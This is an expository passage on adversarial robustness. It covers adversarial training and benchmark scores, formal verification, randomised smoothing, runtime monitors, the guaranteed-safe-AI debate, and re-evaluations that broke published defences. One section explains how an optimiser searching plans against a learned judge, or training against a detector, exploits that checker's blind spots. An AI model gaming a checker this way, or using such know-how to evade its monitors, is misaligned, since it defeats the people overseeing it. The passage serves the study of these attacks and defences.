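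Each ranking assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. The highest accuracy under attack in RobustBench's own table is 73.71%, for a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The newest entries date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports none later. That may reflect fading interest in the benchmark as much as a lack of progress.

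Bunzel ranks a different network first, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists that network at 73.10%. His top ImageNet figure, 62.12% with a smaller budget of 4/255, is for a network modified by the same method, so it also needs confirmation.

### What raised the scores

RobustBench's entries allow a rough version of the comparison that Patel and Han made for language models. The biggest single gain came from changing the training method. Ordinary training gives 0.00% robust accuracy, and the 2018 version of adversarial training gives 44.04%. Three pairs of entries show some of the later progress. All the networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with many filters in each layer. The two numbers in each network's name give its depth and width.

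| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of adversarial training, from 2018 to 2020 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra pictures | 44.04% | 56.17% |
| Extra training pictures | WideResNet-70-16, one team's 2020 work | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Network size, from 28-10 to 70-16 | Extra pictures, the same team | 62.76% | 65.87% |

Training methods, data and network size all helped, with methods helping most and size least. But nobody designed these pairs as an experiment. Larger networks also used more compute, and the developers may have changed other settings, so the table shows the rough size of the gains but not exactly how much each factor contributed.

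Bartoldson and colleagues studied data and model size more systematically. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make up to 300 million more. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law,

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

in which B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated pictures. Quality also changed the best use of compute. With the worst generator, the ideal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of pictures as compute to the power 0.27. With a good generator the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended for language models. Additional pictures are worth more when the pictures are better.

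The fitted law helped the team match the previous record with 20% less training compute and then beat it by 3 points using more compute. Extrapolated further, the law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10^30 FLOP even with unlimited data, nearly a billion times the compute used for their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is unreliable, but scaling alone would be impractical unless the compute estimate is far too high. The team concluded that the field needs more efficient training methods and better architectures.

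They also asked people to label pictures that had fooled their best network. In this small study, people agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the label no longer fitted. A picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong goal for this test. Measured against people instead of a perfect score, the best classifier's gap is about 16 points rather than 26.

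The result also qualifies Elsayed and colleagues' finding that people stop being misled when they have more time to look. Elsayed and colleagues made their pictures by attacking ordinary networks. Attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to change features that people also use, and some of the resulting pictures mislead people who can look as long as they like.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

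Papers on robust classifiers usually report the classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures but seldom include an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench entries. The table gives averages for each test. The fourth column compares each entry with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and the last column compares it with the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

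| Test and perturbation budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below a similar network | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

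The comparison with similar networks better estimates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often use newer designs and much more training data. It is still imperfect, because in 94 of 184 cases Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.

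Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can greatly increase the number of mistakes a classifier makes. The best robust network by Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 4% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. When nobody is attacking, the robust network therefore makes about 1.6 times as many errors as the WideResNet and 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier. A developer has to decide whether attacks are likely enough to justify the extra errors.

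More data may not close the gap in ordinary test error between robust and standard classifiers. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two simple statistical models that additional examples can widen this gap before they begin to narrow it. One practical compromise is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a system of this kind on RobustBench, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, it is 1.5 points more accurate on clean pictures and 4 points less accurate under attack.

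### Extra computation at the time of use

A developer can also use compute after training, to let a model reason for longer before it answers. This works against many text attacks on language models, but McDonald and colleagues point to an earlier test in which it helped little against altered images. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of the reasoning model o1, and 39% of the time with the most compute tried.

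McDonald and colleagues suspected that the extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered picture. They compared three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, a PGD attack tried to make the model misdescribe an object, for example by calling a football a cube. Some prompts included a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust the text if the picture contradicted it. Repeating the description gave the model more to process. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed with a very large perturbation budget of 64/255.

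| Model | Adversarial training | Without the description | With the description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image-processing part only | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most. With a budget of 16/255, it withstood all 100 steps of every attack even without the description. The lightly trained model also seemed to benefit at the smaller budget, where its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard errors were about seven steps.

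In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step about the 200 altered pictures mentioned earlier. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained model and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the extensively trained one. The model without adversarial training improved from 38.0% to 44.5%, which they did not count as significant because the p-value was 0.042 and they required one below 0.01. The gain would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, so this experiment supports a difference of degree in how much reasoning helps the models. The lack of benefit is clearer for the much larger Llama model, which had no adversarial training and gained only half a percentage point.

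The PGD experiments measure how much work an attacker must do, and 63 steps is not much for someone who has the model's parameters. Extra computation can multiply the protection from adversarial training, but in these tests it did not replace adversarial training.

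## Symbolic safeguards: formal rules and proofs

A machine can check an explicit rule exactly, but the rule may still depend on a fragile classifier. A rule about people on a road, for example, relies on a learned model to find the people, so anyone who fools the model also defeats the rule. Engineers can avoid this dependence if they can write the rule in terms of measured quantities or a list of approved actions. Proofs can also rule out some of a model's mistakes, though so far mainly in small networks or for very small changes to a picture.

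### A rule about a pedestrian crossing

Suppose engineers give a self-driving car the rule "never enter an occupied crossing". As a formula, this is

occupied(t) → not enter(t), for every time t

The program that checks the rule receives only camera pictures, and a learned detector labels each one "occupied" or "clear". What the program enforces is therefore "if the detector reports 'occupied', do not enter". Engineers could prove that the braking software always obeys this condition, and the car could still hit someone the detector had missed. The argument has five steps:

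1. The rule names a category, such as "person" or "occupied".
2. A learned model decides whether the category applies.
3. The model makes mistakes on inputs very close to ones it gets right.
4. Someone or something searches for those mistakes.
5. The car can therefore satisfy the rule as the machine checks it and break it on the road.

Serious proposals combine logic and learned models in this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes specifications written in logic that use neural networks to link human concepts to physical states. It places this approach at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 is a complete formal account of everything people want. Even a perfect detector would leave some questions open, such as whether a person waiting at the kerb "occupies" the crossing. Statutes have the same problem with wording.

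Each of the first four steps is open to objection. Some rules need no learned category, mistakes may be rare when nobody searches for them, and a proof can sometimes rule them out within a given range of inputs.

### Rules that need no learned category

The engineers could require the car to stop whenever a laser scanner detects anything taller than 20 centimetres on the crossing. Height and position are measurements, so nobody has to train a model to recognise them. The scanner can be wrong, but its manufacturer can state a margin of error in centimetres, which nobody can do for the category "person". The rule is cruder, however, because the car would stop for a cardboard box and might not stop for someone lying flat.

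A permission lists what is allowed and forbids everything else. Steve Omohundro, who cowrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives an example in the discussion of Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A biosafety board approves a list of DNA sequences, and a small program called a gatekeeper prevents a synthesis machine from making any others. The gatekeeper needs no learned model because it can compare sequences letter by letter. Experts still have to judge which sequences are safe, but they do so in advance, and an attacker gains nothing by making a harmful sequence resemble a harmless one. However, the machine also refuses every useful new sequence until the board approves it.

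A permission such as "Enter only if the crossing is clear" is less helpful, because something has to decide whether the crossing is clear. If that is a learned detector, the safeguard can fail in the same way as the image classifiers.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole car even when they cannot define correct detection. Nobody can write a formula for all pictures of pedestrians, but "the car never touches a person" is a condition on positions in space. The whole car can also tolerate some detection errors, for example by using two kinds of sensor. If a camera and a laser system each miss one occupied crossing in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if the laser system misses a tenth of the crossings that the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, and an attacker would look for objects that fool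 both.

### Why a search changes the risk

Suppose the detector misses one occupied crossing in 100,000 and a car meets 20 a day. One car would then make such a mistake about once in 14 years, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would make two a day. These errors matter, but engineers can estimate their frequency from test drives and decide whether it is acceptable. However, a pattern designed to hide pedestrians from the detector could work repeatedly on every car with that detector, and the earlier test drives would not have revealed it.

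Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, makes the same distinction for AI systems that use a learned judge to choose their actions. A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary cases may still be unsafe when a program searches an enormous number of plans for the highest score. Suppose one plan in a billion is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. Someone who submits a single ordinary plan runs almost no risk, but a program that picks the highest-scoring of a trillion plans will encounter about 1,000 harmful ones and almost certainly choose one.

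Davis illustrates the gap between the two uses with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side.

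A simple classifier shows how this can happen. It squares each coordinate x, multiplies the square by a weight a, adds up the results and labels the point "small sphere" if the total is below 1. It is right everywhere only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, and half the weights are 0.2 and half are 1.4. Every weight is wrong, but a random point's distance from the center is spread across all the coordinates, so its total depends on the average weight, 0.8, which is within the correct range. The classifier would get fewer than one random point in a trillion wrong. A search along a single axis would find an error immediately. The point at distance 1 on an axis with weight 1.4 has a total of 1.4, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to the large sphere.

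Training can carry out the search without a malicious person. If developers reward a driving program for short journeys and penalise it only when the detector reports a person on the crossing, training will favour any approach angle or speed at which the detector misses people. Gupta and Joshi's review of reinforcement learning describes a model that similarly learned to exploit a checker that wrongly rewarded one word.

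### Can training remove the errors?

Davis presents the question as a long-standing disagreement between two AI safety researchers. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and that the physical universe doesn't contain enough compute to remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger model and more data, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

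Davis cautiously favours Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They attacked adversarially trained networks by altering pictures by a straight-line distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The altered pictures also changed the judgments of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The networks therefore shared some of their weaknesses with human perception.

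Robust accuracy rises with more data and larger networks, as Christiano expected, but Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that scaling alone would be an impractical way to reach even 90%. This does not confirm Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that no physically possible amount of compute would be enough.

Another objection, from a reader of Davis's essay, is that adversarial training requires a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each altered example. With pictures, developers assume that a tiny change leaves the label the same. No comparable assumption covers an AI system that searches through plans of every kind, and asking people to judge each unusual plan would be slow and would expose their own blind spots. This objection is persuasive for general plans but is weaker at a crossing, where a small change in each pixel's brightness obviously does not make a pedestrian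 disappear.

Another reader doubted that most useful categories have smooth boundaries because, for example, a tiny change to a business plan may decide whether the business succeeds. Davis answered that a correct function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to learn it is a limitation of the tools. A third reader pointed out that very large image models rely more on shape and less on texture than earlier ones did, which makes them more like people, but accepted that adversarial examples still exist for these models.

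### What a proof about a network covers

Verification tools check whether a network makes any errors within a stated set of inputs. Typically, they check whether changing each pixel value by up to ε can alter the label of a particular picture. The tool may prove that no such change alters the label, find one that does, or run out of time.

The usual method, bound propagation with branch and bound, can be illustrated with a tiny network. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and otherwise 0, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. The claim to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 2, too high to prove the claim. The tool therefore splits the inputs at zero. When x is positive, the unit for −x outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. The same reasoning applies when x is negative,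 which completes the proof.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of this size with a program called Reluplex, which splits cases only when necessary. The 45 networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drone operators how to avoid other aircraft. Each used five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, to choose among five pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that within certain ranges most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found an input that violated a different property.

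The crossing is harder because the engineers cannot write down every input that counts as "a picture with a person in it". They could do this for "directly ahead and approaching", which translates into ranges of angles and speeds. For the crossing, they can prove that no tiny change to any of 10,000 photographs of pedestrians makes the detector miss the person, but the proof does not cover new photographs.

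### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual contest compares verification tools on networks and questions that researchers submit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. A year later, eleven teams competed on 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is worse than no proof. The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 contest.

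| Task of the network | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
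| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The tools thus attempt networks with millions of parameters, and in one case more than 100 million, but a network can be in the contest without any tool having answered the questions about it. How hard a network is to verify also depends on its architecture and on how many inputs may change and by how much. Even VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as Chinchilla. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

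Some of the difficulty is inherent. Katz and colleagues proved that checking networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports work on a similar result for simplified forms of semantic self-verification, and argues that specifying safe behaviour through rules and data has fundamental limits. Such results concern the worst case, so tools can still solve many practical problems.

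Rounding adds a smaller gap between proof and practice. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Near the boundary between two answers, the program can therefore give a different answer from the one proved. For this reason, the organisers of the 2026 contest ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed program and classified separately those that broke the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

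### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to give guarantees for much larger classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It needs only the classifier's labels, so the proof doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

The guarantee works because a small shift of the picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies get the winning label, no change with a straight-line length below

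R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that separates the lower share p of a bell curve from the rest. In the worst case, the winning label's region ends at a flat boundary exactly that far away, and a change of length R is just enough to reach it.

For example, if σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of the copies get the label "person", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 0.58. In a picture with 150,528 values, an attacker who spread a change of that length evenly could alter each value by only 0.38 of a brightness step. The change that switched the panda's label to "gibbon" was about one step per value, which gives a length of roughly 1.5. Certifying against that change with the same 99% agreement would require a σ of about 0.65, and that much noise would hide most of the picture.

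On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a top-1 accuracy of 49% for changes shorter than 0.5. They estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

A small radius also excludes visible objects such as the stickers that fooled road-sign classifiers. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 values, and changing every pixel from black to white is a change of length about 35, some 60 times the radius in the example. The certificate would therefore give the car's engineers no assurance about a pedestrian with a patterned patch on their coat.

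### Checking rules while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks a system's state and proposed actions while the system is running. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority, together with monitors that check whether driving conditions still match the engineers' assumptions. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so if the assumptions fail, a simpler backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

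Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally drives the car, and the monitor checks only whether the backup could still bring it to safety. Suppose the car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and has a monitor that runs ten times a second. Braking takes about 16 metres, and the car covers 2.8 metres in two of the monitor's steps. The monitor can therefore leave the advanced controller in charge until the car is about 19 metres from the crossing. If the crossing might still be occupied at that point, the backup brakes. The calculation works even if the advanced controller is a neural network far too large to verify.

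The monitor still has to determine whether the crossing is clear. If it relies on the learned detector, it will fail when the detector misses a pedestrian. A laser measurement would avoid this but cause unnecessary stops. The calculation also depends on how hard the car can brake. On ice, the car might slow down at only 2 metres per second squared and need 48 metres to stop, so a proof that assumed a dry road would be valid but wouldn't show that the car could stop in time.

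### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to much more powerful AI systems. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system or its outputs against both and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss a dangerous input that an adversary later finds.

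Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a verification tool on its software. The tool ruled out certain programming faults, but gave no guarantee about the landing or even against a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

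The defenders accept that a guarantee depends on its world model. Ammann replies that the model does not need to be exact as long as it never understates the danger. Engineers who assume icy brakes in all weathers do not know how far a particular car will skid, but they know that it will stop within 48 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the result. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

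(1 − ε)^n

over n steps. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this gives 96.5% for an hour and only 42% for a day. Long guarantees therefore need extraordinarily accurate models. Ammann suggests guaranteeing only a short period at a time and moving to a safe state if the next check fails, which suits a car better than a decision with delayed effects.

The two sides disagree most about biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating an entire human body for years, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in a single, very simple cell. Ammann thinks a much narrower check would be enough. If none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, it cannot infect anyone, however the rest of the body works. Such a check would also block some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*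 that the biological modelling such proofs require is far beyond current science. Omohundro's approved list avoids this modelling, which makes it the most convincing of these proposals but also the least ambitious.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the parameters of large models are too complex for formal reasoning. Ammann largely agrees, and says the guarantees concern the world model and the outputs, so nobody has to verify the large network itself. She recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids, but considers it unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the uses for which people now want safeguards.

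In reply to Ammann, one critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape called it "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. He added that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection is weak, since a guarantee with stated assumptions is more useful if monitoring checks them. The request for a demonstration is harder to answer. Others thought the criticism premature less than a year after the paper appeared. But even a reader of Dickson's essay who supports software that carries its own proofs found the more ambitious claims "wildly unrealistic".

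Ammann expects AI assistants to do much of the work of writing formal models, with people checking the results. The 2026 verification contest offers some support for this, since two researchers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But the contest gives entrants finished specifications, and Dickson expects writing the specifications and world models to be the harder part.

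## Procedural safeguards: testing and review

Proofs still cover only small networks or very small changes to a picture, so developers rely mostly on testing a system, submitting the results to reviewers and correcting any faults found. From 2018 to 2020, for example, leading conferences accepted many defences of image classifiers against adversarial examples on the basis of their authors' tests. Other researchers later tested 22 of these defences with stronger attacks, and 20 did worse than their authors had reported.

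### Defences that passed their own tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, using the threat model in each paper. Seven depended on the same flaw, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows four of the results.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original authors' attack | Accuracy in the re-evaluation |
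|---|---|---|
| Converting brightness values into a coarse code | 50% | 0% |
| The same code with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the picture with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The shared flaw was a hidden or misleading gradient, which stops the usual attacks but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In the second row, the added code weakened the defense, since adversarial training alone gives about 50%.

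The original results for that defence already showed that the test was too weak. Adversarial examples made for a different model reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defence reduced it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more can always copy one who knows less, so the better-informed attack should have done at least as much damage.

The other two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, withstood re-evaluation. The variant's claimed accuracy was only about 16%, at half the usual perturbation budget.

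Researchers responded by testing more carefully. The share of defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They informed the researchers behind each defence, who confirmed the results in 12 cases.

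Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to represent different ideas, so they were not a random sample. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier, but not all failed completely. One team had combined several adversarially trained detectors and, as far as Tramèr and colleagues could tell at first, had done everything right. The re-evaluation lowered the accuracy of one version of this defence from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%.

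The stronger attacks used only known methods. Many authors had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. One team's version of a standard attack lacked a step, which made it much weaker. Such mistakes are easy to miss, because a test that finds no weakness looks the same whether the defence is strong or the test is poor. Authors also have little reason to keep searching once their attacks have failed, and reviewers usually judge a written account without repeating the tests.

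Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while its designer must show that there is none. Passing a fixed list of attacks can't show this, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops every attack on the list.

### The re-evaluation of a 2024 defence

A more recent case shows that the testers need checking too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. It combines predictions from many of its internal layers in a way that limits the influence of any single one. Without adversarial training, it reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used by RobustBench. These results rivalled the best on the RobustBench leaderboard.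 The changes needed to fool the classifier also tended to look like the wrong class to people, as researchers had previously seen in robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code, which is for a somewhat weaker version than the best one in the original paper. They tested the classifier on 100 pictures from each collection.

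| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best attacks designed for this defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The cause was again a misleading gradient, this time produced by the random noise and the method of combining layers. The RobustBench leaderboard does not accept defences that give random answers, so its rules would have excluded this one.

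Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation by running it on a classifier they had altered so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound evaluation would have found an example every time, but this one did so in only 60% of cases. Planting known faults in this way takes little effort, and the original team could have done it before publishing.

The first version of the re-evaluation also contained a serious error. It reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. Each round started from the picture altered in the previous round, so a limit of 8 brightness steps could grow to 160 over 20 rounds, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The testers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures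 in the table come from their corrected version. They now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier, but called the result preliminary. The two sides tested different models, so both figures may be right, and both are far below 48%. Fort also showed a lecture audience two pictures altered by successful attacks, and the audience mostly agreed with the classifier's "wrong" answers. This is weak evidence because the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some attacks change what people see.

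The original paper was a preprint, so this is a failure of the authors' own testing and not of peer review.

### What a run of successful tests shows

Even a flawless test on sampled inputs measures only the average failure rate. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%.

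Even a failure rate just under 0.03% would mean almost 60 failures a day for the fleet of 10,000 cars in the earlier example, which meets 200,000 occupied crossings daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the test drives all took place in clear weather, the bound does not cover fog. It does not cover inputs that somebody has deliberately chosen, either.

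In the simplified "panda" classifier described earlier, a random change of one brightness step per value would change the answer only if it shifted the score almost 200 times as far as such changes typically do. A tester could try a trillion of these changes and see no failures, yet an attacker who knows the weights would succeed on the first attempt.

More random tests would not close this gap, so testers must search for failures as an attacker would. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but if it finds nothing, a different search might still find one. Testers cannot put a figure on that risk comparable to the 0.03% bound, because nobody knows what share of all possible searches they have tried.

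Robust accuracy combines the two kinds of measurement, because it averages the results of a worst-case search over random pictures. Even against the leading CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, an attacker who can choose among ten random pictures has a 95% chance of finding at least one on which the attack works.

### Tests that match no real attacker

A rigorous test can also address the wrong danger. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed the literature on defences and found that most papers assumed an attacker who is given a randomly chosen picture and may change it only very slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work under those limits, but found none.

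Stop signs were the most common example in the papers. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers can see the changes and don't mind. A driver who altered a number plate to fool a traffic camera might only cause a person to look at the photograph.

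Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten-digit classifiers that nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they changed the images visibly but left the digits readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A second, cruder kind of change required no knowledge of the model and typically caused an error within six attempts.

An attacker may not need to alter a picture to fool a classifier, because every classifier gets some unaltered pictures wrong. The attacker can submit one after another until a mistake occurs. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. The best robust network by Bartoldson and colleagues gets 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, which gives an attacker an even chance of an error within 11 pictures. For the best ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 0.5%, an even chance takes about 140 pictures.

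Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models. He suggested choosing a classifier according to how often attackers are likely to be present. If a defence costs d points of ordinary accuracy and adds g points under attack, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

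d/(d + g)

For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers just compared, d is 5.8. If the ordinary one classifies every attacked image wrongly, g is 73.7 and the threshold is about 7%. This calculation assumes that attackers behave as they did in the test, which the rest of the paper gives reason to doubt.

The paper's criticism applies to claims about security. Small perturbations remain useful for studying how classifiers work. Goodfellow originally introduced them as a simplified problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to others, but by 2018 it had not. The paper recommends starting from attacks that people actually make. One group, for example, noticed that spammers misspelled telltale words and built a filter that could handle the misspellings, though it still made mistakes.

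### What better procedures can do

This record can also be read as support for procedures. The false claims came to light because other researchers could test them. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete public code at the time, but by 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all 13 defences they tested. RobustBench added a standard test and a public ranking. In the 2024 case, outsiders published a re-evaluation within about three months, the defence's author found the error in that re-evaluation, and the testers corrected their figures. The first round of testing failed both times, but the longer process reached a reasonably accurate answer.

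Independent testing protects users only if it happens before release, and the law may have to require it. Tramèr and colleagues did not know of any working product that depended on the defences they had broken, so the late correction probably harmed nobody. If a company had relied on one of those defences, the correction would have come after the product was in use.

Standard tests have limits too. AutoAttack is easy to run on almost any classifier, so it is useful for catching weak defences. But Tramèr and colleagues found that it only partly defeated two defences they could break completely, and in 2024 it missed most of the weakness. They conclude that no automatic tool can replace a person who studies the particular defence.

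Aviation and medicine also use procedures to compensate for fallible parts. Aircraft carry duplicate instruments and crews follow checklists, while new drugs go through trials and doctors continue to report side effects after approval. With such procedures, a system can be much safer than its components. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which cannot depend entirely on recognising stop signs because they must also cope with signs that have blown over.

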